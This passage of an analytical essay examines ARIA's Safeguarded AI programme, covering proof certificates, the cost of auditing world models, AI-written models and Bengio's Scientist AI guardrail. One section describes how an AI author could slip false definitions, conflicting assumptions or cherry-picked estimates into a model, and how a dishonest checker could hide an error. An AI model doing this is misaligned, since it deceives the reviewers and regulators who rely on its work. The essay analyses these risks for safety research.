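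ARIA wrote that rapid AI progress had falsified "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". That hypothesis is about who gets access to dangerous AI, not whether people can model the world well enough for a safety proof.

According to Ammann's thesis, the overall change happened because AI has progressed faster than expected and timely international agreement to use verifiers has become less likely. Dalrymple added that software projects give quicker feedback. None of these reasons is a finding about world models. ARIA doesn't report that anyone tried to write an adequate model of a power grid and found it impossible.

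The change does reduce how much we will learn, though. A second phase on physical systems would have directly tested the weak version of the hypothesis. Verifying a firewall is a much easier test, because the proof has to cover data packets and a processor but not weather, fuel or customers. Ammann still wants to move on to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve, but her thesis leaves open whether there will be another call for applications in 2027, the programme's last year.

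### What the programme has produced

The application project that ARIA features most prominently concerns supply chains for medicines. Its leaders, from the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in them. They built a library and mathematical models of the processes, then looked for places where a verified AI would be useful. They are now working with industrial partners to build and test systems. HASH has also released a database engine and a query language that it considers a close match for the programme's technical requirements. This is useful groundwork, but it isn't yet a certificate that an AI running a supply chain will keep some harm below a limit.

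The theory effort has narrowed. In Azimuth's *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* (2025), John Baez, a mathematician who helped develop some of the methods involved, described a meeting of 60 researchers in Edinburgh. By his account, all but a few of the theory teams had been cut off from the main project and could do what they liked. The remaining work was software for programming with category theory, the theory of composition that David Jaz Myers and Sophie Libkind had begun to publish, and some example applications.

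ARIA listed Vanessa Kosoy's project as closed by September 2026. This matters because the world model in the 2022 hypothesis was meant to be infra-Bayesian. But the project may simply have reached the end of its contract, and Ammann's thesis still requires the modelling language to express Knightian uncertainty.

Myers, Libkind and others were supposed to finish a 300-page account of the whole theory by September 2026. In July, Dalrymple told The Cognitive Revolution that he still expected it in September. No public copy seems to have appeared by early December, and ARIA's programme page doesn't mention one. A delay of a few months would be normal for a document of this kind.

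The programme's proof database, Kolm, is at an earlier stage. It is meant to let huge numbers of AI agents work on one proof at once, checking each piece as they add it. It should also be able to import proofs from Lean, the language mathematicians most often use for computer-checked proofs. Dalrymple said in July that some code was on GitHub but was "very, very early", and there has been no sign of a usable release since. He expected that by the end of 2027 there would be useful tools for modelling systems such as supply chains, drug manufacturing and power grids.

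After more than two years, the programme has theory, early software and some models of supply chains, but it has not published a world model that people could use to test the hypothesis.

### Feasible, but too late

When Dalrymple proposed the Open Agency Architecture in 2022, he thought it would take five to ten years, which meant 2027 to 2032. Connor Leahy, who ran the AI safety company Conjecture, told him 30 to 60 years was more likely. Dalrymple still thinks his own range was about right, but he now thinks that would be too late. He told The Cognitive Revolution that the method would have had to be ready by mid-2026 to stop anyone from deploying a dangerous superintelligence.

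He gave up on the agreement that the plan required because, according to news reports, China is trying to build its own version of the machines that make advanced chips, which only the Dutch company ASML can currently supply. The attempt could ruin an agreement even if it fails, because China's leaders have less reason to accept limits now if they think it might succeed.

His estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe has also fallen, from above 70 percent in 2022 to below 5 percent, mostly because he finds recent models increasingly wise in conversation. He concedes that he can't pass this evidence on to anyone else. He now expects many well-behaved AIs as well as rogue ones, and he wants the well-behaved ones to use formal tools to prove things to each other and cooperate.

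This new purpose still requires good world models. Suppose one AI sends another a proof that a factory can make only masks. The second AI can check the proof in seconds, but it learns something about the factory only if it has reason to believe the proof's assumptions about the robots and materials.

Dalrymple said that the original approach was technically feasible. His pessimism is about timing and politics, so he has not joined the critics. But his confidence is weak evidence for the hypothesis, because he proposed it and nobody has yet built a model broad enough to show whether he was right.

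### What an audit would cost

Dalrymple's estimates of the effort have varied widely. In 2023 he thought the whole project would cost less than the Large Hadron Collider, which took around $5 billion to build. In 2026 he spoke of thousands or hundreds of thousands of scientists auditing the model with help from AI.

These figures can be compatible, depending mainly on how long each scientist would have to work. If a scientist costs $100,000 a year, 5,000 of them working for a year cost $500 million, a tenth of the price of the collider. A year's work by 300,000 scientists costs $30 billion, six times the price of the collider, but if each spends only two weeks checking the part they know best, the total is about $1.2 billion. Dalrymple has not published a calculation behind either estimate.

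Having experts audit even a very large model might be affordable. If two experts each spent an hour on every one of a million assumptions, the audit would take two million hours, or about 1,250 years of full-time work, and cost $125 million. Verifying the seL4 microkernel took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, by the count in Ammann's letter. (The lower figure of 11 person-years leaves out work on tools that other projects could reuse.) At that rate, verifying a system of 30 million lines would take 87,000 person-years. AI can do most of the verification because a computer can check the proofs, but it can't take over the audit in the same way.

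Missed errors are a bigger problem than the cost. Suppose one assumption in a hundred is wrong, giving 10,000 errors, and each expert misses one error in ten. If the experts' mistakes are independent, about 100 errors remain after two readings and ten after three. But if nobody in the field would notice 1 percent of the errors, because everyone learned the same wrong thing, at least 100 remain however many people read the model.

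A certificate uses only part of the model, and a proof checker can list the assumptions that a given proof relies on, so reviewers could concentrate on those. If there are 2,000 of them, chosen without regard to whether they are true, and 100 of the million in the model are wrong, we should expect 0.2 errors in the list. But the planner's choice isn't random. A false assumption can make a dangerous plan look safe and cheap, which makes the planner more likely to choose it, so the proofs that reach the reviewers may contain far more errors than this estimate.

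Reading every assumption separately isn't enough, because two that are each reasonable may still conflict, and a million assumptions form about 500 billion pairs. Omissions are even harder to catch because they aren't on any list.

### Can AI write the model?

AI systems have been writing small world models for several years. In 2024 Hao Tang, Darren Key and Kevin Ellis presented WorldCoder, an agent that explores a simple environment, such as a grid of rooms, and writes a Python program describing how the environment works. When the program doesn't fit what happened, a language model revises it. WorldCoder needed far less experience than ordinary reinforcement learning, and people can read the program it writes.

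WorldCoder also looks for an optimistic program, meaning one that explains its experience so far and in which it can reach its goal. This is a sensible way to explore a game, because the agent then checks whether the door really opens. In a safety model, the same preference would be dangerous. The grid's records from mild winters fit both a model in which gas plants freeze together and one in which they don't, and a system with this preference would choose the second.

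In 2025 Piriyakulkij and colleagues extended the approach to the video games Pong and Montezuma's Revenge with PoE-World, which combines many small programs that each describe one regularity. Text2World, also from 2025, tested whether language models could turn written descriptions of planning problems into formal models. Reasoning models did best, but even the best one had limited ability. The language models tested are now nearly two years old, so the result is weak evidence of what AI can do today.

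AI has made faster progress on software. Ammann's letter cites a 2025 benchmark in which models had to write code for more than 12,000 specifications and prove that the code met them. They succeeded on 82 percent of tasks in one proof language, 44 percent in another and 27 percent in a third. Her thesis mentions that Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own, a job that would take human engineers between 2 and 17 weeks. AI will probably soon be able to draft formal models faster than people can read them, if it can't already.

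But these tasks came with a specification or an existing program to check the answer against. A model of the gas supply has neither, so someone has to compare it with the actual gas supply.

Even in software, a proof can establish less than it seems to. Early in 2026, general-purpose AI translated the compression library zlib into Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original. This guarantee is valuable, but a program that leaves every file unchanged would also satisfy it. People would notice that gap at once because they know a compression program should make files smaller, but a similar gap in a model of cell chemistry might go unnoticed for years.

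Researchers are working on the collaboration between people and AI this would need. The Topos Institute, where some of the programme's theory originated, released three versions of its modelling tool CatColab in the first half of 2026 and in September began a series on formal modelling with language models.

### A proof that nobody needs to read

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. A person looking at one line per second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days just to look at every line. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct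 on 21 November, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

They could do this because a small program, Lean's kernel, checks every step. People only had to make sure that the computer had checked the right thing. The hypothesis takes a few lines to state in Lean, and mathematicians had already defined the function it is about. Lean can also list every axiom that a proof uses. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs three well-understood axioms, so a fourth would be easy to notice.

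A certificate for the grid dispatcher could also be 17 million lines long. Its conclusion might be just as short: the probability of a blackout during a day is below one in ten thousand. But its axioms would include the usual three and thousands more, such as "two stations fail in the same five minutes with probability at most one in ten million". Lean would accept the certificate whether or not that axiom is true, because the failure rate of power stations isn't a mathematical fact.

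A better proof wouldn't make a world model's assumptions more likely to be true, and those assumptions are what people have to trust. The Riemann proof, for example, shrank by a factor of more than 200 in five days, to 76,000 lines, without any change in what people had to trust. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician outside Anthropic, confirmed the shorter version with his own computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

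This is a strong argument for the part of Dalrymple's plan that lets an untrusted AI write incomprehensible proofs, but a much weaker one for letting such an AI write the model.

### What an AI author could slip in

An AI could produce a false model without any bad intention. If developers reward it whenever the verifier finds a proof, they also reward false assumptions, because these often make proofs easier. An AI with goals of its own could add false assumptions on purpose and then propose a plan that exploits them. In either case, the errors could be hard to detect.

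An error might be in a definition. Suppose the model counts a station as failed only if its machinery breaks. The limit on double failures could then be true, and a turbine expert would approve it. But a station that has run out of gas hasn't "failed" by this definition, so the proof treats it as still supplying electricity.

Two assumptions can also combine to exclude a whole class of events. Suppose one assumption, taken from an engineer's handbook, is that a certain power line can always carry at least 400 megawatts. Another, from the heat equation, is that the line can carry at most 380 megawatts on a hot, windless day. Together they imply that hot, windless days never occur. This isn't written anywhere in the model, but a proof can use it to skip all such days. Reviewers can catch the problem by asking for an example of a hot, windless day that the model allows, but they would have to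 think to ask about heat, just as they would about frozen gas plants.

Selective use of evidence is harder to catch. A quantity usually has several published estimates, and an author can pick a favourable one each time. If a risk is the product of twelve factors and the AI chooses a value 20 percent too low for each, the product is too low by a factor of about 15. Each choice might pass review because the estimate comes from a respectable paper.

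Developers can make all of this less likely. They can use different AIs to write the model, search for plans and check for mistakes, and reward the checkers for every error they find. In her thesis, Ammann also calls for tools that show auditors edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions, and that record where each choice came from. These tools seem worth building even if the strong version of the hypothesis is false. But AIs that one company trained on similar data may share blind spots, and a dishonest checker could deliberately leave out the error that matters. Ammann acknowledges that how much AI can help still depends on how aligned and reliable it is. One of her open questions is whether leading models will stay reasonably steerable through 2030.

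A regulator who receives a certificate for a controller also needs a way to confirm that the company installed that controller and not an earlier version. Ammann's thesis lists this as an open problem, along with how to let outsiders check a proof that contains confidential information.

### Weighing many theories

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has proposed a system called Scientist AI that would avoid the need to write one enormous model by hand. He and his colleagues described it in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). The system would generate many theories that could explain the data. It would then answer questions by weighing these theories against each other, favoring those that are simple and fit the data well. Developers could use it as a guardrail that estimates the risk of another AI's proposed action. Bengio founded LawZero in 2025 to develop the idea.

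Suppose the dispatcher proposes to rely on gas for a winter day, and the guardrail has two theories:

| Theory | Weight | Risk of a blackout that day |
|---|---|---|
| Stations fail independently | 99% | 0.003% |
| Cold weather can freeze several gas plants at once | 1% | 5% |

The weighted average is 0.99 × 0.003% + 0.01 × 5%, or about 0.053%. This is about five times the limit of one in ten thousand, so the guardrail rejects the plan even though the dangerous theory has only a 1% probability. A guardrail that used only the first theory would have approved it.

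*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio and colleagues, 2024) examines how much we can trust the weights. The true theory's weight almost certainly approaches 100 percent as data accumulate, provided that the data are independent samples from one unchanging source, the true theory is on the list with some positive starting weight, and no other theory on the list predicts exactly the same data. The grid may violate the last condition in mild weather, when the two theories in the table predict nearly the same thing.

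They also considered data that aren't independent, which is the more realistic case. The true theory may then never win, but it is unlikely to lose badly. If its starting weight is w, then

P(its weight ever falls to δw or below) ≤ δ.

The reason is that the expected value of 1 divided by the true theory's weight never increases as data arrive. A large fall in that weight must therefore be rare. If the true theory starts with a weight of 1 in 1,000 and we want 99 percent confidence, the guardrail should consider every theory whose weight is above 1 in 100,000 and act on the highest risk that any of them gives. In the example, it would treat the risk of a blackout as 5 percent.

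This method also takes the worst case over a set of possibilities, but here the set depends on the data. It has the same weakness when the set gets large. If each extra bit in a theory's description halves its starting weight, a true theory that takes 100 bits to describe starts at about 10⁻³⁰. To be confident of including it, the guardrail would have to cover theories with weights down to 10⁻³², and some of those would probably predict disaster whatever the AI does. A realistic theory of a power grid would take far more than 100 bits. The guarantee also assumes that the true theory is on the list, and Kosoy developed infra-Bayesianism to avoid that assumption.

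No computer can go through all the theories, so a neural network has to approximate the result. Bengio and colleagues argue that the right training objective has the correct probabilities as its best solution, so more computing power should bring the network closer to them. This is attractive because in many other designs more computing power makes the AI more dangerous. But the argument describes where training would end up if it went on long enough, and doesn't limit the error of the network LawZero has at any particular time. A guardrail with an unknown error can't support a claim of one in a million. For safety verification, the most useful progress from LawZero would be a proven error bound for a network of realistic size, not just better average predictions.

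### What is lost when nobody can read the model

With an explicit model, an engineer who knows about frozen gas plants can find and correct the wrong assumption about double failures. A computer can then list every certificate that relied on it and is now invalid. In a trained network, the same assumption may be spread over billions of weights. The engineer can ask the network about gas plants, but a good answer doesn't prove that the network uses the same assumption when it scores a plan. Retraining it to fix the error might also change its answers about other things.

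Responsibility also becomes harder to assign. An expert can sign a statement about how cold it gets in the region, and a court or regulator can later ask the expert to justify it, but nobody can vouch for a billion weights in that way. The 2022 hypothesis required human understanding for this reason, and a Scientist AI would satisfy the requirement only if people could read its theories and check how it weighed them.

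On the other hand, a system that has learned from every published account of power failures might account for the cold spell when the people who write an explicit model overlook it. The two approaches could work together. If a Scientist AI puts the chance of several gas plants freezing on the same night at 1 percent a year, and the explicit model rules it out, the engineers know which assumption to investigate. They can ask the gas company, so they don't have to trust the AI's figure.
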